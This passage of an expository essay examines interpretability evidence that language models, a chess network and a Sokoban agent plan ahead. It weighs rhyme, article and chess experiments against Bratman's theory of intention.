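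To test the effect beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with a silver moon casting its gentle light, and without injection the model ended the second line in "night". With "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the lines they present as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

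### How far the evidence goes

The 70 per cent figure measures how often the model writes towards a word that researchers have forced on it, so we can infer little from it about how often the model plans a rhyme without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word or that the model may not always plan, but their results fit either explanation.

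The researchers also describe their examples as existence proofs and a biased sample, because they chose cases where their method had worked. For the carrot couplet, they showed that steering mattered only at the line break, but Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, points out that they give no figure for how often this holds across poems. Results from other models are mixed. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found that only one of the open models they tested relied on rhyme information at the line break.

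The transcoder may also misrepresent how the model computes its output. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with their largest transcoder and got the same most likely next token on only half of the prompts, though they had left out the easiest ones. They can add correction terms for a particular prompt that make the outputs match exactly, but the transcoder may still compute the output differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one way this can happen, using a small artificial model whose workings were known. Transcoders turned a computation with many steps into a sum of short ones, and the usual penalty on active features favored this. The path from sound to rhyme to "rabbit" may therefore be longer or more complicated in Claude than in the graph.

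This affects the details of the path more than the main finding. The researchers changed activations in Claude itself, and they regard the effects on its output as their most important check. When they removed "rabbit" or added it in poems where it didn't belong, the endings usually changed as they predicted. These results would be hard to explain if the state at the line break had no influence on the line.

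### Which roles the rhyme fills

Changing the state at the line break changes what the model later writes, so the state largely fits what Bratman means by control of conduct. But Bratman requires more than influence, and whether the state meets that requirement depends on whether the model has settled on a word.

The evidence for means-end reasoning is surprisingly good for such a small task. A plan to end on "rabbit" is partial because it doesn't specify the rest of the line, which the model fills in as it writes. How the model gets to "rabbit" also depends on the poem. In the carrot couplet it uses a comparison with hunger, and in the moonlit poem it uses a path that the light falls on. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, sees a similar relation in the choice of the final word. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *#26 Iwan Williams*, he suggests that the feature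 for producing a rhyme represents an end and activates "rabbit" and "habit" as suitable means.

Bratman defines the role by what a state does, so the state could still play it if the model simply learned that lines about rabbits often contain comparisons. That may well be how the connection arose, and a person's sense of how to lead up to a rhyme presumably also comes from reading a lot of verse. Executive representations, such as the one that guides an arm towards a window, raise a stronger objection because they also shape the steps before their goals. Guiding the words of a single line is therefore not enough to show that the model has an intention.

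To filter options in Bratman's sense, the model would have to rule out even otherwise attractive words if they were incompatible with its planned ending, before weighing the remaining options. The experiments show that the planned word "rabbit" makes suitable words more likely. Other words then become less likely because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, but this is still weighing options against each other.

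The position test isn't evidence of stability, because steering towards "green" failed to change the ending before the line break as well as after it. A simpler explanation is that later passes read the ending from the line break and ignore a "green" feature placed anywhere else. The cached entries at the line break never change, but that isn't evidence of stability either, since the same is true of entries for endings the model never uses. To test stability, an experimenter could leave the line break alone and add something in the middle of the line that made another rhyme more attractive. To test tracking, they could force an awkward word into the line and see whether the model still ended it with "rabbit".

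### Two candidates at once

Williams mainly doubts that the model has committed to a rhyme. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and Williams thinks each has some influence on the words that follow. The line can also end differently when the model is sampled again. In Williams's hypothetical example, seven runs out of ten end in "rabbit" and the rest end in something else. People can want to spend the same holiday in Denmark, Thailand and the United States, but an intention is supposed to select one destination and rule out the others. On Williams's view, the features at the line break bias the outcome without settling it. In this respect they are more like Bratman's two desires, to play basketball and to finish a paper, than like an intention to do either.

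Williams accepts that researchers may yet find another state in the model that settles the choice. But he suspects the difficulty is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and biasing the output is good enough for the tasks they perform.

The fact that both candidates are active doesn't prove much unless "habit" still influences the line while "rabbit" is in place. A traveller who has picked the early train can still have the later one in mind. The model switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", which shows that the second candidate can take over, but not that it was already having an effect. A better test would be to suppress "habit" alone and see whether the ordinary line changed.

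Runs of the model on the same prompt all reach the line break in practically the same state. If some runs then end in "rabbit" and others in "habit", that state must have left both endings possible. The endings can't vary if the software always takes the most likely token, as it did for the published couplet, so this test requires random sampling. Different choices by a person are weaker evidence. Someone who takes the early train today and the late one tomorrow may have settled the question on both days, because they were in a different state on each day.

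Still, an intention doesn't guarantee success. Bratman's absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop and may ride past it. If the software occasionally draws an odd word and the line can no longer end in "rabbit", that is more like a slip than indecision. It would be more like indecision if the line ended in "habit" because that word's feature had been making it likely all along. Counting how often each ending occurs could not separate these explanations, since a strong desire would also produce "rabbit" most of the time.

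Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, offer another reply to Williams. People often keep a Plan B in mind and may carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open, so an unchosen option can affect how someone acts even after they have decided. This is a good reason not to treat every influence from "habit" as a failure of commitment. But a fallback should take over only when something goes wrong with the first plan. A traveller who has settled on the train, with the bus as a fallback, doesn't take the bus when the train is running normally. The suppression experiment fits the idea of a fallback, because "habit" took over when "rabbit" was unavailable. If the endings varied while "rabbit" was still available, that would fit Williams's account better.

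Perhaps the model decides at the line break only that the line will rhyme, and not which word will end it. Bratman's video-game player, who tries for two targets but can intend only to hit one or the other, would then be a close parallel. The "green" experiment is weak evidence against this. A plan to rhyme should exclude "green", yet the model wrote a line that led to "green" and didn't rhyme. But a strong enough intervention might override a real plan, just as a shove can move someone who intends to stand still.

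The choice may also narrow as the model writes. After "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" is a natural ending and "habit" a strange one, so the choice could be open at the line break and settled a few words later. It wouldn't matter that a random draw had helped settle it, since Bratman's traveller also picks arbitrarily between her two trains. The model might similarly pick a direction when the software draws "like", and give "habit" no weight after that.

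This could be true, but attribution graphs are badly suited to showing it. Both candidates remain in the cache, so a later pass could drop "habit" only by reading the stored information differently. That would probably involve a change in attention, which the graphs hold fixed. Jacopin found some evidence of such changes in a small open model, where certain attention heads shifted when an intervention replaced one rhyme with another. In the study's two small models, however, intervening at the line break had no effect, while intervening at the last token before the rhyme did.

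Late settling also weakens the claim that the model plans. If the model settles on an ending only at the last token, the choice comes too late to guide the rest of the line, and if it settles at "like", the choice can guide only the few words after that. The best evidence of means-end reasoning concerns the choice of "like", which the model made while the features at the line break still represented both endings. To answer Williams fully, researchers would need to find a state that had already excluded "habit" and then helped determine the words leading to "rabbit".

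## Whether open-weight models choose words ahead

Anthropic doesn't publish the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers can't repeat the carrot couplet experiment. They can study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. These models often come in families of similar design but different sizes, so researchers can also test whether planning appears only in larger models. The "14B" in a name such as Qwen-3 14B stands for 14 billion parameters.

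In the 2024 study that distinguished pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues also looked at model size. They measured each model's error in predicting text, so lower scores are better. GPT-2, a small model, scored 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with short-sighted training. A version that could use only the current word scored 5.33. The short-sighted model therefore got about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text without learning to prepare for later words. In the Pythia family, the gap between normal and short-sighted training widened as the models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. We can't tell from these average scores whether a model prepared for any particular word. Researchers have since chosen tasks in which a later word constrains an earlier one.

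### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen call planning that a model doesn't write out "latent planning". Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in it if it has an internal representation of a token or concept t that

1. causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to output a context that licenses t (backward planning).

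The next token is at position n + 1, so a state that only promotes the next word doesn't count. A context licenses a word if it prepares a place for that word, as "an" does for "accountant". The same representation has to meet both conditions. Both are causal, so a probe alone can't establish either.

This rules out some earlier evidence for planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated an experiment in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence that introduces an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in some models, including Llama 3 8B. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the original animal usually stayed. The words before the animal showed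 little sign of backward planning either. For example, a model may write "a small, curious" before "fox", but the phrase would suit many other animals.

### The article before the noun

The bookkeeping example comes from Hanna and Ameisen's main task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun. The task includes 458 such descriptions of professions and concrete things, 105 of which require "an". Each prompt opens with a solved example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist".

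All the Qwen-3 models were right more than 80 per cent of the time when the answer was "a", but the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". When the answer was "an", accuracy improved with size, and the 14B model exceeded 80 per cent. Smaller models often failed even though they could identify the noun. When the experimenters supplied the correct article, Qwen-3 8B gave the expected noun in more than 80 per cent of cases, but it was less reliable at choosing "an" itself.

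To find planning features, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features active at the word "is" that promote the expected noun or respond mostly to texts containing it. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activate others that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero on examples that a model got right made the correct article less likely. Raising them to five times their normal activation on examples that it got wrong made the correct article much more likely. Both interventions affected "an" almost exclusively, which makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs to anticipate the noun only to choose "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not produce the same improvement.

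Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models failed on "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. They seem to have learned the connection between noun and article, but the noun is often not active enough at "is" for the connection to matter.

The features for "accountant" might instead raise the probability of "an" directly at the output, because their numbers happen to resemble those for "an". A model that also generally tended to write some article at this point would then choose correctly without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating both interventions while holding all other features at their normal values, so that only direct effects remained. Setting the planning features to zero did less harm than before, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Much of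 the influence therefore passes through other features, presumably including those that promote "an".

Hanna and Ameisen also use a second task to address the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, so that writing "an" already begins the word. In this task, a model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. The results were similar, though it is much less plausible that "is 1 dog" is a unit. But the mechanism doesn't extend to every case of agreement. In Spanish, where the models chose between "el" and "la", they had few planning features and the interventions did little. When the researchers boosted the noun features in the middle of ordinary stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

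Maar and colleagues found a link between noun and article in much smaller models. They tested 23 models from four families, with 1B to 32B parameters. A model can reasonably answer "What large mammal is endangered?" with "a whale" or "an elephant". When they steered a model towards one of these nouns at a single token near the end of the question, the matching article also became more common. The effect was consistent across all 23 models.

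Maar and colleagues' result does not necessarily conflict with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models, because Hanna and Ameisen counted correct choices, while Maar and colleagues measured shifts in frequency. For example, an intervention might raise a model's probability of writing "an" from 10 to 30 per cent while "a" remains its most likely choice. That would be a shift in the right direction but not a correct choice.

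### Whether a line leads up to its rhyme

A model has only one word to prepare between "is" and "accountant". It has more to prepare in a line of verse, and the two groups disagree more seriously about that case.

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines. They generated these lines with Qwen-3 32B to avoid couplets that the models had memorised. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent counting pairs that share only a vowel. The larger models appear to write most of the second line without using the rhyme. Then features that mark the approaching end of a line become active, and the models attend to the end of the first line, where features represent the sound to be matched. When the researchers activated these end-of-line features early, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

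To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and substituted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of couplets, a respectable rate given how often they rhyme without interference. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed by more than random sampling would explain.

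Steering may change a line's words without making them lead up to the new rhyme. To test whether the words did so, Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines that the models had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the models supply it while steering them towards the new rhyme. If the steered lines prepared for that rhyme, the models should have produced it more often after them, but they produced it about equally often after both kinds of line. When the models supplied the last word without steering, they ended even the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward when they rhyme but show little backward planning.

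Maar and colleagues conclude that models from 1B upwards do both. They steered the models as in the "golden light" example, by adding 1.5 times the average difference in activations between two rhymes at one token at the end of the first line. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they used 85 first lines to calculate the averages and 20 others to test the effect. Except in the weakest models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as correct rhymes do without steering.

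Their evidence for backward planning is a regeneration test. After a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test removes the first line and the word "trick", so the model has to fill in the missing word without seeing the line it was meant to rhyme with. If it still produces words like "trick" more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes, the remaining words must make that sound more likely. Every model showed this effect. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

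Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the first line, which Hanna and Ameisen left in place and Maar and colleagues removed. A model that can use the first line may find a rhyme for almost any unfinished second line, so it could be easy to miss a small benefit from wording that prepares for the rhyme. Without the first line, even a slight benefit can be detected. Both results can be true if the second line's wording makes its rhyme slightly more likely but adds little when the first line is present.

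The regeneration test has its own weakness, because lines can share a topic as well as a sound. After a first line about a dark evening, "night" is a likely ending for the second line whether or not the model planned it. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but it may not remove it. Lines that end in "light" and "night" probably have more in common than their rhyme, and some of that could enter the average, although Maar and colleagues did try to balance the words within each sound.

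The groups agree more about where in the line the rhyme has its effect. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the effect mainly to two attention heads, which are units within an attention layer. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect word choice only at certain points, usually late in the line. In the couplet about the brick house, the model had already written "enduring" when steering changed "every trick" to "sun and rain". Copying only these two heads' output from the steered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect in four couplets.

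Hanna and Ameisen also found some local preparation in Qwen-3 14B. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also used such features to steer the openings of simple children's stories, and steering toward "dream" sometimes produced phrases like "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of attempts gave a coherent text that contained the word and had adapted to it. Both groups describe something closer to planning a phrase than a line.

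### What the end of the first line contains

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but this is weak evidence for a plan. That word already has the sound the model needs to match. Changing its activations in a low layer is rather like changing the word in the prompt, which would affect any model that can rhyme, including one that selects a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own. If a state there governs the rhyme, the model must have put the information there before starting the second line.

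Ma and Rui examined the internal states of Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest with 70B parameters, at the line break. They call a state a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can recover the coming rhyme from it especially well, and they call a position a "causally active planning site" if replacing the state there redirects the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break recovered the rhyming word clearly better than a probe one token later. On ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

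Ma and Rui then took pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying at the line break redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma 3 27B, where it worked 63 per cent of the time at the best layer (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). In this model, copying at the last word works in the lower layers but stops working around layer 30, where copying at the line break begins to work. Five attention heads account for nearly all of the transfer. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large and shows no such effect, so size alone doesn't produce it.

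Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, but their finding for Gemma 3 27B agrees. Together, the studies suggest that the line-break state in Claude is one possible arrangement among several. They also support the warning about probes, since rhyme information can be read from Llama 3.1 70B at the line break but apparently has no causal effect there.

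Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their patching experiment tests forward planning but can't show whether Gemma 3 27B uses the state at the line break to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, because steering at that position also changed what the model produced in their regeneration test.

### A particular word or only a sound

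In the Claude experiment, the features at the line break stood for the words "rabbit" and "habit". The open models may have represented only a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they could change the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only as models get larger.

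This helps to explain a negative result from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature that promotes a particular later word, then suppress it. The model counts as planning if the suppression changes the next token, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word. When they gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met the criteria. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, probably from "had to grab it". Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. Under their criteria, a model that had prepared for the sound but not for any one word could easily count as improvising too.

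The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. One task was to sort pairs of values by the second member of each pair. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma, which left room for an instruction containing the number 1, the position of the second member counting from zero. Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. This resembles the "an accountant" example, since the comma is useful only because of what comes later.

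Another of their examples is less convincing. The model wrote a formula containing "(n+2)", and the researchers trace the plan for "2" back to the lowest layer at the word "find" in the prompt. If the task read "find the n-th tetrahedral number", as such tasks usually do, the model hadn't yet read what it had to find. The feature may well have affected the formula, but it couldn't yet have been a plan for it.

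| Study | What the researchers changed | How they tested the words in between | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Sound features at the end of the first line | Whether steered lines make the new rhyme easier, with the first line present | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | Activations at one token at the end of the first line | Whether lines favour their rhyme with the first line removed | Both kinds, from 1B upwards |
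| Ma and Rui | Activations at the last word or the line break | They did not test them | The line break matters only in Gemma 3 27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Features for one particular later word | Whether any of them change | Improvisation in Gemma 2 2B |

Part of the disagreement remains. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that Qwen-3 models choose the words of a line to make a rhyme possible, while Maar and colleagues think that even small models do so to some extent. Deciding between them would require running both tests on the same lines from the same models and measuring how many words before the rhyme any preparation begins. Both groups agree that planning is weaker in small models. Maar and colleagues also found more of it in models with instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. This fits the coding results, where the version of Gemma 2 2B without instruction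 tuning solved tasks that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning.

### Longer distances and unused options

A rhyme is seldom more than ten words away, but Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied lookahead over much longer distances in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They gave four models with between 24B and 32B parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 2,000 stories. Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and recorded whether each event changed something within a character, between characters or in the world around them. The researchers then tested whether a probe could predict, at the end of each event, which kinds of change would come next.

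In all four models, the probe did better than base rates for at least four further events. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on the text alone, and the probe clearly beat these only for the next event. Its success on later events may therefore not reflect a long plan inside the model. If two characters have quarrelled, for example, a reader can infer from the text that more social change is probably coming.

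The researchers also steered OLMo 3.1 32B along the direction that a probe had learned for social events. At the second-highest strength, this raised the share of such events in a story by 17 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24. In Gemma 4 31B, where probes had done best, similar steering in either direction reduced the share and often spoiled the text. The OLMo result is only weak evidence of a plan, because the researchers steered at every token. They may have influenced each event separately as it came up, without changing any state carried from one event to a later one.

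Planning can also involve more than one possible future. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tests this with small networks trained to find a route through a set of connected points. Each problem has two correct routes and a decoy, with no points in common between the correct routes and the decoy. After a network had found one correct route, the researchers asked whether its state before the first step had also contained information about the other. They reduced states and routes to short codes and calculated the mutual information between them:

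I(A; B) = sum over all codes a and b of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Mutual information is zero if knowing one code does not help predict the other. For short routes, a network with ordinary training carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. For longer routes, where it found a correct answer only 60 per cent of the time, the ratio was 1.45. For short routes, the early state also carried more information about the second step than about the first, as one might expect if the network worked back from the goal.

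Williams had doubts about Claude because "habit" remained active beside "rabbit". The route networks are a useful comparison because they also retain information about an option they don't take. But the researchers did not intervene on the networks, so this information may have had no effect on what they did. The researchers also measured the networks' state before the first step, when even a person might still be choosing.

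### Which of Bratman's roles the tests reach

The experiments with articles and rhymes give good evidence that internal states influence later words, which is the larger part of controlling conduct. They also give some evidence of means-end reasoning, which is strongest for articles, where a state for the noun activates a state for the article that has to come before it. In rhyming, it is still unclear how much of the line is chosen to set up the ending.

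The choice of "an" comes closer to filtering than anything in the Claude experiment, because the model has to reject "a", which is an attractive default. But the effect depends on how active the noun features are, and boosting them can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The features therefore seem to favor "an" without ruling out "a", which is less than filtering requires.

Hanna and Ameisen came close to testing tracking, though for another purpose, when they supplied the wrong article and let the model continue. Bratman's traveller who misses a taxi looks for another one instead of cancelling the trip, and a person who meant to say "accountant" but said "a" would probably correct the slip. The most persistent Qwen-3 models wrote the expected noun despite the wrong article in 30 to 40 per cent of cases. When given the wrong choice of "is" or "are", the smaller models kept the correct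 number and produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were better at choosing a verb to suit the number, but after a wrong verb they were far more likely to change the number to suit it, and they tended to write "1" after a wrong "is".

Gemma 3 27B behaved differently in a similar test by Maar and colleagues. One question was about seven keys, four of which were lost. Steering made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers inserted "is" without steering, the model never answered "1", which suggests that steering had changed the answer itself and not only the verb. Without steering, the model also kept to an answer that didn't fit "is". But this isn't evidence of stability, because the numbers seven and four were still in the prompt and the model could have worked out the answer again.

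None of these tests shows whether the model has settled on a word in Bratman's sense. A state for "accountant" can meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions while a state for "bookkeeper" is also active and favours "a". The software then samples an article. If it samples "an", "bookkeeper" no longer fits, so the sampling may have settled a choice that the model's internal state had left open.

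## Planning in networks that play chess and Sokoban

In some chess positions only one move wins, whereas a sentence can be continued in many good ways. Researchers can therefore choose positions whose best sequence of moves they already know and look for that sequence inside a network. They have looked for plans in two kinds of game-playing network. One plays chess and computes every move from scratch. The other plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, and carries its internal state from each step to the next, so it could keep a plan for a whole game.

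### A chess move that depends on a later one

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess program built around a neural network. It normally combines the network with a search over possible moves and replies. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network alone. In a single forward pass, the network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability. Even without search, it plays far better than most amateurs. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at each of the 15 layers.

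In one of Jenner and colleagues' test positions, White wins by moving a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. After the pawn takes it, White's rook gives checkmate on another square. This rook move is the third move, counting both sides' turns, and without it the knight move would be a blunder. Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to be enough for these.

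To find out whether the third move affected the choice of the first, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a pawn. They picked changes that spoiled the winning move for Leela but hardly affected the smaller network. They then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered board's run into the normal run, and measured the change in the winning move's log odds, where p is the probability that Leela gives it:

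log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

At layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight that connects these two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for probes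 trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

### Three explanations of a readable future

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes three explanations for why a probe can read the future from a network. The network may encode knowledge of its environment, such as which states can follow which. It may have computed the consequences of a particular action. Or the probe may have learned to work out the future from information that the network holds for other reasons. More than one of these can be true at once, and the probe's success alone doesn't show which are. Whether the information guides what the network does is a separate question in every case.

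Sion ran into the third problem while designing an experiment on Gemma 4 31B. The model read a description of a small maze-like graph and chose between two first steps. Sion then used a probe to try to identify a state on the path the model had not taken. In the first design, the correct answer was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt in all 300 trial graphs, so a decoder could have found it from the printed rewards alone. Sion changed the target and tested the probe on pairs of related graphs. The probe got both graphs right in 2 per cent of pairs, compared with 19.5 per cent for a simple predictor that used features of the text and the model's choice.

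A follow-up revealed another shortcut, since a decoder that identified the chosen path could infer the unchosen one by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of graphs in which the model's choice and the decoder's information about the candidates were identical, but the right answer switched from one candidate to the other. A decoder relying on that information alone must give the same answer both times, so it can be right at most half the time. With this shortcut removed, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not reliably better than guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model represents no unchosen paths, because a different probe might have found them.

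The chess evidence holds up quite well against these worries. If the decoder were computing the answer itself, it should have done nearly as well on the random network. The patching and attention experiments don't depend on a decoder, and they show that the information affects the present move. It is harder to tell whether Leela computes the consequences of a sacrifice or has learned from its training games that certain kinds of sacrifice tend to work.

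Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence for computation. Probes could still recover some information about the seventh move, though much less than about the third. The attention head in layer 12 also seems to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it begins at the first move or later in the sequence. Cruz then chose positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move in one line of play often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network were comparing where the two lines lead. But Cruz accepts that these results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

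### Winning moves that the network gives up

Representing a good line of play doesn't guarantee that Leela will follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its middle layers to see which move it would have made had it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. Look-ahead still seemed to work here. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved, and cutting the same attention weight made the winning move less likely.

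Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. They had calculated the steering direction from ordinary positions and chosen its strength on other puzzles, so the steering wasn't tailored to these. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

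The network's value output, which estimates the chances of winning, also rated the position after the lost move above the position after the chosen one in 97 per cent of cases. So an experimenter could correctly read a winning sequence from the middle of the network and still mispredict its move. In the terms of Bratman's 1988 design for an artificial agent, the sequence in these puzzles is more like a recipe than an adopted plan, because it represents a way to win that the network hasn't settled on.

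### Starting again at every move

Suppose Leela plays the knight sacrifice and the pawn takes the knight. The network then receives the new board and runs again. It will probably choose the rook move, but the activations that represented this move during the first pass are gone. The original network also received earlier board positions, though not its own earlier activations. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to use only the current board, so in their experiments nothing carries over from one pass to the next.

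The state for the third move therefore helps to bring about the first move but has no control over the third. On Bratman's theory, this makes it part of the deliberation about the first move and not an intention to make the third. A person might likewise think "if he takes the knight, I have mate" while still deciding whether to sacrifice it. The network does some means-end reasoning, because it favours the sacrifice for what it makes possible, but all of this reasoning serves a single decision. The network settles on a move when its output favours one clearly enough, but only at the end of the pass, when there is no more reasoning for the choice to shape.

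The question of stability doesn't arise, since no choice lasts until new information arrives. Leela could produce White's sacrifice, capture and mate, and adjust if the opponent replied differently, by choosing well on each new board. Someone who watched the whole game might still think that White was following a stable plan.

### A route stored in a network's memory

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can push a box but not pull it, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area.

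The agent, the network that plays the game, learned by trial and error. It received a reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. Its designers gave it no rules and no planning procedure. It has three layers, which run three times before each action. Each layer's memory includes 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network carries this memory into the next step, and the output of its top layer also feeds back into the bottom one. Information can therefore keep circulating through the layers for the whole game, whereas in an ordinary language model it moves only upwards unless the model writes it out as text.

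Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one probe to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both probes could also answer "never". Each probe's only input was the agent's memory at that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the corresponding part of the board. This makes it unlikely that the probes were solving the puzzle themselves. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, most of the arrows joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

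Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found that a probe could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with about 90 per cent accuracy, even on hard levels.

### What happens when researchers edit the route

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long way, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. They then edited its memory with the directions that the probes had learned:

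new memory at a square = old memory at that square + probe's direction for the chosen label

The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route, and added the appropriate direction where the long route began. With edits at the top layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random directions of similar size, these figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. After an edit, the decoded plan often changed to show a connected route along the longer path. They had edited only a few squares of this route, so the network must have filled in the rest.

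These edits don't show that the new plan would have lasted without help, because Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues report that when they stopped forcing a poor route on the agent, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. They also found edits harder to make on standard difficult levels, where changing a box's planned direction produced the intended push only 49.3 per cent of the time. Many of the failed edits would have pushed the box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent.

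### Time to think

Both teams also made the agent stand still at the start of a level while its network kept running. Over five such steps, the plan that Bush and colleagues decoded became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without this extra time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it could solve only with that time.

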